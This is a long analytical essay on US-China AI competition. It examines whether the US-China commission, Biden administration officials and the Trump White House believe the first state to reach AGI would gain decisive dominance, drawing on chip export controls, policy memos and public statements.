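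The commissioners set out their evidence on AI in a chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It opens by claiming that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour. Those technologies include batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. The commissioners are more careful about AI itself, writing that leadership in it has the potential to reshape the balance of power and that its military uses may give one side a strategic advantage in an Indo-Pacific conflict. The chapter's boldest prediction of dominance is about quantum technology and comes from Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

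The military evidence is about AI that existed at the time. The commissioners cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which looked at almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Only 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Of those, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and 4%, or five contracts, for command and control. The commissioners call this a dated snapshot. They also describe a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which Chinese troops showed off during an exercise in Cambodia.

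The commissioners come closest to describing a decisive advantage when they report that Chinese military experts think AI could help China track an enemy's submarines and land-based nuclear forces. They do not discuss whether China could then destroy those forces before any of them fired. They conclude that AI could transform the military balance by helping both militaries analyse data, make decisions faster and find targets. This describes an ordinary arms competition, in which each side improves.

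There is even less evidence that China is racing for AGI. The commissioners describe a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, a policy of spreading AI through industry, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and about 50 companies developing AI models. A government might do all of this whether it wanted AGI or better factories. In the pages on AI, the term AGI appears only in the recommendation. In those pages, the commissioners also put the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and cite the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, who said Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

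The commissioners may have known more than they could publish, because they received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex. The briefing topics they list, such as Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance, do not include AI, though the list gives only examples.

### How the commissioners explained it

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to militaries, gave the simplest public explanation. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024). He added that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which is a much weaker claim than saying AGI would give a decisive military advantage.

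Kuiken, who says he put the idea to his fellow commissioners, gave a different reason in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about Chinese AGI, which may explain why the report has so little of it. Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks, but thought it critical for the United States to move first. When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

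Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was asked in the same interview whether a race to AGI needed more regulation. He said he was more worried that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead. Neither man described how AGI would defeat a nuclear power. Their comments show that they thought being first was very important and preferred an American lead to a Chinese one.

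### The missile-gap comparison

Lovely mainly criticised the commission for proposing a militarised race without offering evidence that China was racing. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the recommendations. He also listed basic errors about AI. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, call the company OpenAI "a closed model", and write that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". Lovely thought these mistakes showed that the writers didn't know enough about the subject. He also objected that the commission had no plan for controlling the AGI it wanted to build.

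He compared the episode to the missile gap of the late 1950s, when Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

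The comparison fits Helberg's remark better than it fits the report. Politicians who warned of a missile gap claimed that the Soviets were ahead, but the commissioners wrote that the United States led in most of what AI requires. The report lacked evidence about what China was trying to do, which is harder to check than the size of an arsenal. Intelligence agencies could eventually count Soviet missiles, but a data centre looks much the same whether its owner is pursuing AGI or building ordinary commercial software.

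Kuiken's argument is also the best defence of the commission. If AGI might be decisive and spies might miss a rival's programme until late, a government that waits for proof may get it too late to respond. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which made the two-year lag look out of date. The technical errors matter less than Lovely suggests, because someone can confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right about the importance of AGI.

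But the commissioners gave very little support for the first "if" in this argument. Without that support, the same reasoning would justify a crash programme for any technology that might be decisive and that a rival might be hiding. The argument also leaves out how an American project might change China's plans. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China is already racing, and that an American Manhattan Project would make China start in half of the cases where it was not. The project would then raise the chance of a Chinese race from 20% to 60%. Whether it would still be worthwhile depends on how much better it is to lead a race than to avoid one, which the commissioners did not discuss.

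### What happened to the recommendation

The proposal moved slowly at first. In February 2025, according to Axios, the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill. Kuiken said the commission had largely left it to the executive branch to work out the contracts. Helberg, who supported the idea, later joined that branch as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, a job that would not normally include running a weapons programme.

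The commission's first recommendation in 2024 was devoted to AI, but the first of the 28 in its 2025 report was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. This body would bring together offices that handle export controls and sanctions. The commissioners also wanted a large initiative to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes their reason, that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, among other gains.

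By 2026 the commission's researchers had a different theory of how China might win. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument is about the diffusion of AI. Chinese factories that use AI generate industrial data, which can improve the AI, and open models reduce the computing power that factories need. China might therefore build an advantage even if controls on the chips used for training succeed.

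Kuiken, by then vice chair, made a similar argument in August 2026, when the commission published a paper on China's use of data. He said the most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site hostile to the commission. The annual report followed on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) named AI, chips and data security as the report's main concerns. The chapter topics in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the "AI tech stack", from chips to applications, and the ways China turns data into "assets and ammunition".

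If the commissioners had been sure that the first state with AGI would dominate all others, they would have had good reason to put the call for an AGI project first every year until Congress acted. The change of emphasis suggests that at least some of them were not that sure. This is weak evidence, though, because the commission needs new proposals for each annual report and its 2024 recommendation still stood.

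Members of Congress have continued to talk about a race. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a hearing in June. But a lead in AI can mean many things. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worried mainly that cheap Chinese AI would spread through the American economy as Huawei's telecoms equipment once did, and be just as expensive to remove. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models are already in use. A legislator could support these measures without having any view about AGI.

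### The 2021 commission and the 2025 memo

An earlier commission had already persuaded much of Washington that AI was a contest with China. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chair. Its 2021 report warned that the United States was unprepared. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, its main proposals were more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with AI companies and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. These proposals are sensible for anyone who thinks AI will be an important military technology, and they don't depend on the contest having an end point or on the first country to reach it keeping its lead.

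Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, to carry on the commission's work. In January 2025 it addressed a memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, which goes further than the USCC in several respects. The organisation proposed several Manhattan-style programmes at once, arguing that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and that more than one attempt would be affordable. It also proposed an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general, and a steering committee modelled on the one behind early work on radar and the atomic bomb. It expected the "next level" of AGI within the year, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

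The memo gives more evidence about China than the USCC did. It names two institutes in Beijing that openly aim to build AGI, and notes that the United States has no national programme with that name. The difference is real, but an institute with that aim is far from a Manhattan Project, and its aim doesn't show what China's leaders want. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who heads one of the two institutes, doubts that enlarging today's language models will lead to AGI.

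The paper's case for AGI is mostly economic. It compares AGI to electrification and digitization, which made the United States rich and powerful without disarming other countries, though it also promises "dominance for the next century". A companion paper, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, calls AGI likely the most consequential technology of the century, which is also a claim about importance rather than decisive military advantage.

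The memo's most unusual proposal is that the National Security Council should prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals have weaponised against the United States. Its examples are biological weapons platforms, autonomous cyberattacks and propaganda aimed at Americans. Destroying a weapon already in use is self-defence rather than a preventive attack, but "delay" suggests acting against an unfinished system, and the memo does not explain how to distinguish the two. A Chinese official reading the memo could reasonably conclude that influential Americans wanted plans for attacking Chinese AI.

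In March 2025 Schmidt himself warned against a Manhattan Project, arguing with Hendrycks and Wang that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke rivals and invite sabotage.

### Researchers, companies and the idea of a race

The idea that AGI would be decisive reached Washington partly through researchers who took government jobs. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, cites a WIRED investigation that traced much of the work on the 2022 export controls on advanced chips to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for the 2021 commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the idea spread through these policy circles that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly,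 and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. How far Biden's officials accepted this has to be judged from their own words and policies.

People worried about AI helped fund this network. Open Philanthropy, one of RAND's donors, funded CSET and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI and had close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses in its article that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder.

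Companies had more direct reasons to talk about a race. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Other companies have used China to argue against regulation, as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook did before the Senate in 2018 and opponents of a Californian AI safety-testing bill did in 2024. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes it as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

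The companies use the race to argue for different policies, though. Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since the race can be used to justify both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them, an official's mention of it is weak evidence of what that official expects AGI to do.

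Transformer's article, which draws heavily on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, shows that companies promoted the idea of a race and often benefited from it. It does not show that any particular official accepted the idea for that reason, and it acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Helberg's case is hard to judge because his public position matched Palantir's commercial interest. But eleven other commissioners voted for the same report, and Kuiken says the Manhattan Project idea was his own.

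People often come to believe ideas they first heard from someone who stood to gain from them, so the origin of these ideas does not show that officials are insincere. Some of the people who brought the ideas into government also held them before they had power. Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk long before anyone could build a career on export controls for AI chips. Making money from a belief does not prove that it is false or feigned either. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to promote the AI boom, but it is also a bet he could lose. It will pay off if companies keep building data centres, whether or not AGI can defeat a nuclear power.

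The origin matters more for how much weight to give officials' agreement. Suppose an official would repeat the claim that China is racing for AGI 90% of the time if it were true, and 30% of the time if it were false. If three officials repeated it after investigating separately, the odds that it was true would rise by a factor of 27, taking a listener's confidence from 50% to 96%. If all three were repeating the same briefing, the odds would rise only by a factor of three, taking the listener's confidence to 75%. When many people in Washington have read the same essays and worked at the same few institutes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even if they are all sincere.

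Some officials do check such claims. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017, seven years before the USCC's report, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

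## What did the Biden administration's officials believe?

In 2022, about two years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. He described them in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Officials tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in an AI race, then played out both sides' moves to see how the race might unfold. The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The details remain secret, and Sullivan won't say how the exercise ended.

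AGI seems less central in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, which reports that the planners considered everything from trade wars to real wars, and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". Sullivan revealed one assumption, that the United States would keep its controls on chip exports to China. Donald Trump later loosened them, and Sullivan conceded that the assumption may have been a failure of imagination.

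The exercise shows that senior officials were treating AGI as a matter of rivalry between states before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. It doesn't show that anyone expected AGI soon or thought it would be decisive, because governments rehearse many events they think unlikely. Ben Buchanan, a White House technology adviser, said in an interview carried by The Cipher Brief (2024) that the administration had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT, and he too mentioned the chip controls.

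### Why the administration cut off China's chips

Those controls are better evidence of belief than a planning exercise, because the United States had to give something up to impose them. For years American officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors. In September 2022 Sullivan announced a new aim: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the administration stopped sales to China of the most advanced chips for training AI and the specialised tools needed to make them. Its stated aims were to slow China's military modernisation and to limit human rights abuses that rely on surveillance.

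WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, some of them anonymous. The plan began with restricting China's access to chipmaking tools. If China couldn't make advanced chips, its AI developers would depend on American suppliers, and Washington could decide later how to use that leverage. Buchanan had argued in 2020, before joining the White House, that computing power was a key input for AI and that time was running out to restrict China's access to it. By 2021 some officials thought dependence was no longer enough, because Chinese companies could buy the best American chips and nobody knew what large language models might be able to do with enough of them.

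The former officials gave WIRED different reasons for supporting the controls. Some said they were explicitly thinking about AGI. Others worried about particular uses of AI, such as propaganda, automated hacking and synthetic bioweapons. A few had a concern that had little to do with AI, citing reports that a Chinese company might have used American software to develop chips for a supercomputer, which the Chinese military then used to develop hypersonic missiles.

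Some of these officials also accepted the premise of the dominance doctrine, that a country's lead would compound as AI helped to build better AI. But WIRED doesn't name them, and it says key officials expected "major" advantages, which is a weaker claim than decisive ones.

The officials who spoke under their own names gave more ordinary reasons for the export controls. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department after three decades at the Pentagon, was sure that AI was the future of warfare. He thought military planners would rather face a China that lagged technologically, whether or not a turning point was coming. His boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, told a newspaper near the end of Biden's term that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. It's hard to see how she could have been so relaxed about the controls if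 she expected the first state with AGI to dominate all others.

Tarun Chhabra, whom several former officials credited with pushing the policy through, was more insistent. He told WIRED that American technology should not help adversaries build AI for use against American "troops, strategic assets, and critical infrastructure". "Strategic assets" often means nuclear forces, so he may have been thinking of something close to a disarming attack, but the remark is too short to tell. He now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which campaigns for strict controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that controls on chipmaking tools depend on what Washington can do before China learns to make its own. A temporary lead like this is most valuable to someone who expects something important, such as AGI or a war over Taiwan, to happen before it runs out.

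The administration accepted several risks to get this lead. American companies would lose sales, and China might retaliate or build a chip industry that needed no American parts. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential tools, had not yet agreed to matching controls, so American toolmakers could have lost business to Japanese and Dutch competitors while China kept modernising. Sullivan points out that Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion when it complained about the controls and is now worth trillions, but officials could not have known in 2022 that this would happen.

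The officials also tried to avoid a cycle of escalation with China. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan says his staff considered Chinese retaliation before they acted and kept to a principle he called "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a small number of the most advanced technologies. The White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did, and the administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 after Nvidia designed a chip for China that just met the old limits. But it never treated the chips as worth a general confrontation. Under what The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) calls the Sullivan doctrine, the United States sought to stay several generations ahead, an aim that makes sense for almost any important technology.

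*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the policy in The Cairo Review, says it grew out of a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". "Unspecified" is fair, because none of the officials quoted in these accounts explained how AGI would defeat a nuclear power. They may not have needed to, because slowing a rival down can seem prudent even to someone with only a vague idea of what the rival might achieve.

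### What Biden signed in 2024

The administration's fullest public statement was *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued in October 2024, which gave orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and most of the cabinet. The public text does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. Its main category is the "frontier AI model", a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar tests. The best models of any year would meet this definition, so officials could carry out the orders without agreeing on whether AI would ever match human beings.

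The memorandum uses the phrase "decisive edge" only in a passage about history, where Biden credits American national security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain such an edge. Rivals eventually built their own versions of all three, and none of the three let the United States disarm the Soviet Union. Biden is more guarded about AI. He writes that its future is impossible to predict with certainty, that the forces behind recent progress show little sign of weakening, and that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". He warns that if the government is too slow to use it, the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". If he expected the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy, he could have used a stronger phrase than "losing ground", though he might have had diplomatic reasons not to.

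The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) makes slightly stronger claims than the memorandum. It gives the memorandum's "fundamental premise" as the expectation that progress in the most advanced AI will soon matter a great deal to national security. The White House also announced that foreign spying on the American AI industry had become a top-tier intelligence priority. The memorandum's public text orders only a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days, so either the press office exaggerated or the classified annex goes further.

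Most of the orders are about using existing AI. They cover hiring, procurement, computing facilities, security and rules for acceptable use. Sullivan later said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2025, that America led at the frontier but was behind in applying AI to national security. An official who thinks diffusion decides who benefits from a technology would worry about this gap.

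A few orders suggest concern about something more dramatic. The government's AI Safety Institute was to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The Energy Department was to test them for nuclear risks. But the institute's tests depended on the companies' cooperation, and the companies remained free to decide what to build. Biden did not propose a national AGI programme. The commission asked Congress for one less than a month later.

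Readers can't draw a firm conclusion from what the public text leaves out, because the annex covers sensitive matters, including countering rivals' use of AI. If officials had written about AGI as a weapon, they would have done so in the annex.

### What they said in private

Senior officials seem to have spoken more bluntly when reporters weren't quoting them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column published three days before Biden left office, describes background conversations with what it calls his "high command". These officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to China. Each decision was meant to stop China from getting there first, and "nothing else matters, they basically said".

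The word "basically" shows that this is the columnists' summary, not a quotation. If the summary is accurate, beating China was the administration's overriding aim in AI. The column doesn't record what the officials thought China would gain by winning.

Sullivan warned on the record in the same Axios column that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". His examples were the spread of lethal weapons to many more people, mass unemployment and a flood of misinformation, and did not include a Chinese victory over the United States. He also said Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, which would continue the talks on AI risk that the two governments held in 2024.

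Two other passages in the column are easy to mistake for Sullivan's opinions but are the columnists' own. They write that staying ahead in AI makes the Manhattan Project seem tiny, which suggests that being ahead matters enormously. They also predict that the race will have no single winner, because rivals will soon match any breakthrough through research, hacking or spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

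TIME comes closer to describing a decisive military advantage. It reports that officials believe AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyberattack. It adds that the first country to have AGI might therefore find a way to take a rival's nuclear arsenal offline. It names no official who holds this view, and the claim about nuclear weapons may be the reporter's own inference. The article appeared in August 2025, so the officials could have been from the Trump administration.

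### What Sullivan has said since

Since leaving office, Sullivan has been more precise about how likely he thinks AGI is. Asked on the Cognitive Revolution podcast how "AGI-pilled" he was, he called the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments have to plan for. He did not think it was inevitable, even by 2030, because very smart people disagreed about it. He said that if it came, it would change warfare and nearly everything else. The risks he listed included a rival having "wonder weapons", along with cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists.

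He also admitted that he has a hard time with abstractions such as "recursive self-improvement leading to a nation of geniuses in a data center". He sounded sceptical, but he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion, sent it to many people and rang technologists to ask whether it was right. Some told him it was entirely credible, and others were less convinced.

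Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that competition between the US and China would have no "end state where one side just wins and the other side loses". He expected the competition to be intense, but thought the two governments could keep it from becoming a conflict, even with very powerful AI. Someone who was sure that AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage could not easily believe this. Sullivan was defending his own record and had an interest in presenting it as calm and manageable, but he could have done that without ruling out a winner.

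### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan's most systematic treatment of the subject is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. They argue that people who disagree about AI policy are often making different assumptions about three questions:

- Will AI progress to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it is very good at some tasks, poor at others and eventually slows down?
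- Will it be hard or easy for rivals to catch up after a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it waiting to copy and spread what others invent?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight combinations, which they call worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China racing? | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | An arms race that could give the winner lasting advantages |
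| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | A period alone at the top |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreading quickly to many hands |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | A brief period alone at the top |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | A long contest in innovation |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | A comfortable lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI systems around the world |
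| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman write that if AI leads to superintelligence, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". But how long the lead would last depends on how easily others can copy the leader's AI. In Worlds 1 and 2, where copying is hard, the leader has time to use its advantage, and in the extreme case nobody else ever catches up. They use this limiting case to test policies and do not assume it will happen. In Worlds 3 and 4, where copying is easy, the lead might disappear quickly, though they warn that even a brief gap could leave a country dangerously exposed. If AI is bounded, a narrow lead at the frontier matters less than getting good systems into wide use, at home and abroad.

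They never define "decisive" or discuss nuclear deterrence, so they leave open whether the winner in World 1 could disarm a nuclear rival. They say that if the United States reached superintelligence first in World 1, it would have to decide whether to try to stop others from reaching it, and they raise a similar option for World 4. They don't say whether this would include using force. Burdette and Demelash thought preventive attack was more likely in this situation.

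Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities for the eight worlds. They want policymakers to choose the one they think most likely, make policies that suit it, and then check that those policies would also avoid the worst outcomes in the others, above all in World 1. They say Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy and China is racing, but they do not recommend one in advance.

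### Conviction or insurance?

This way of thinking can justify expensive measures against an unlikely danger. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30%, the chance that catching up would then be hard at 50%, and the chance that China would be racing at 50%. The probability of World 1 is then 7.5%. If chip controls reduced China's chance of winning in that world by ten percentage points, they would reduce the overall chance that World 1 happens and China wins by only 0.75 points. The controls would still be worth having if that defeat would be more than about 133 times as bad as their cost. An official who pictured the defeat as permanent subordination to Beijing could easily believe it would be that bad, while thinking that World 1 would probably never happen.

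An official's support for chip controls is weak evidence of which world that official expected, because the controls are useful in more than one. According to Sullivan and Feldman, they would slow China down in World 5 and might buy time in World 3, although in World 7 they might do little or even backfire. Sullivan also gives more than one reason for the controls. He told The Verge that American chips help China train frontier models. He added that they help Chinese companies run their models in data centres around the world, which is a concern about market share rather than superintelligence.

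If the administration had been convinced that the first state with superintelligence would dominate all others, it would probably have wanted much more control over the companies trying to build it. Sullivan was still unsure in his last week in office whether the government's new relationship with these companies should rest on regulation and support or on "something more ambitious". Other factors could also explain this caution. Officials had only two years after ChatGPT appeared, were also dealing with wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and may have thought private companies would make faster progress if left alone.

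Still, most of these officials were probably insuring against a possibility they thought uncertain. The 2022 exercise, the broad case for the controls, the careful wording of the memorandum and Sullivan's statements since then all fit that reading. Sullivan published the eight worlds a year after leaving office, so they may make his earlier thinking look tidier than it was. Some of the staff who designed the chip controls probably held the stronger belief and persuaded colleagues who had other reasons to agree. Biden's opinion is harder to judge, because his signature on the memorandum shows only that he accepted its wording.

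Sullivan's view had changed little by October 2026, when he spoke at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, though smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. He also said that the most important race might be to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, and that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. On Aschenbrenner's theory, by contrast, a six-month lead might be enough to win everything.

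## What does the Trump White House believe?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Donald Trump about the idea the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). He also wrote the line in capitals, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, and added that America would continue to lead China "and all others". By 14 September he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

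Only the president could order an American attack on a foreign AI programme, so this statement matters more than any other American official's on the subject. It is also one of the least informative, because Trump did not say what the winner would gain. He was in Ireland, explaining why he did not want to slow American companies down, and by "winning" he meant staying ahead of China. He didn't mention AGI, weapons or a point at which the race would be over.

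### What Trump says the winner gets

When Trump does say what the US stands to gain from AI, he usually talks about money. In August 2026 he wrote that communities that refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor", while those that accepted them would have jobs and far lower taxes. He added that China "could not be happier" about the opposition to data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. That remark presents China as a competitor that gains when Americans build less.

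Trump's other statements are about how big AI will be and who is ahead. In a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he says AI may be "bigger than the internet, bigger than anything else". At an AI summit he declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, a line the White House published on its website. In January 2026 he said "We're leading China by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated that claim half true, because experts put the lead at a few months. Someone who thought a few months could be decisive would need to know which description was right. Trump doesn't seem to have treated the difference as important, though a politician has obvious reasons to exaggerate a lead.

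Trump made another remark in Ireland that is more revealing than the slogan. He blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Most people who expect superintelligence to overturn the balance of power also think it could escape human control, because both views depend on the same assumptions about what it could do. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all hold both views. Trump dismisses the second, so he probably doesn't share those assumptions. He could still believe that AI will be both overwhelmingly powerful and reliably obedient. He has also sometimes sounded less dismissive of the risks, as on 4 December, when he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

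Data centres became a major issue before the November 2026 midterm elections, and Superville and Tang report that Trump kept supporting them while politicians in both parties distanced themselves from them. His support is better evidence of what he believes than a slogan, because he could have won votes by saying less. It shows that he thinks AI is very important, but it doesn't show that he thinks AI is militarily decisive, because the wealth he promises would be reason enough to build data centres.

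The strongest account of Trump's beliefs comes from journalists. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk*, a 2025 column, puts him "squarely" in the camp of people who think America must keep its economic and AI advantages or face a world dominated by communist China. In that camp's theory, as the columnists describe it, a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would make American economic and military dominance "evaporate". The word "decisive" is the columnists' own, and they do not quote Trump saying anything like it. They also complain that his tariffs were undermining America's efforts against China. American chip controls work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree to hurt their own companies' business in China, and the tariffs had given them reason to reconsider. Trump's advisers told the columnists that the tariffs were part of a plan to build a coalition of trading partners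 on better terms for America.

### "The metric is market share"

Trump's advisers have been much clearer about what winning means. At a conference in September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said the race covered the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that the aim was for most of the world to use the American one. "The metric is market share," he said, as quoted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, although nobody has a good way to count those processed on Chinese systems.

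Krishnan thought both economic dominance and national security depended on market share. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American systems is easier for Washington to influence and harder for Beijing to spy on. But a race for market share is very different from a race to AGI because it has no finish line. A country can hold 60% of a market without disarming its rivals, and a company that reaches AGI first could still lose customers to a cheaper competitor. A state that is behind can also win share back later, so it has little reason to resort to bombing.

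David Sacks, Krishnan's boss, who was then Trump's "AI czar", used almost the same definition a few months earlier. He said on his podcast that there was "no question" that future armies would consist of drones and robots run by AI, then defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". So he takes military AI seriously, but he describes victory in terms of a market. He may have chosen that definition because his audience was investors. Even so, if he expected AI to let one country defeat all others, he could have said so, and it would have been a better argument for his policies than market share.

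In clips from the same Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum uses more military language, saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says only that America is ahead and wants to stay there. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings's China centre, says the administration often uses the race to explain its drive to limit regulation and produce more energy, which is part of Burgum's job.

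R. David Edelman, who worked on technology in the Obama White House, goes further on the podcast. He calls the race "a rationalization of policy", a justification American officials adopt after they have decided what they want. He thinks some people on both sides sincerely see a race, but that it does not motivate most American policy. His fellow guest Kyle Chan describes a strong American focus on AGI, "if not obsession", but mainly among companies. Edelman's claim is hard to test, since a sincere believer in the race would also want more power stations and fewer rules. It does fit the order of Trump's arguments in September, when he brought up the race in response to people who wanted to regulate.

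### What Trump has signed

The administration's main statement of AI policy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. These are what one would expect from Krishnan's definition, since they amount to inventing the stack, building it and getting other countries to adopt it. The fact sheet also announces a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, where the White House stresses adoption and a chain of command running from the president to the soldier.

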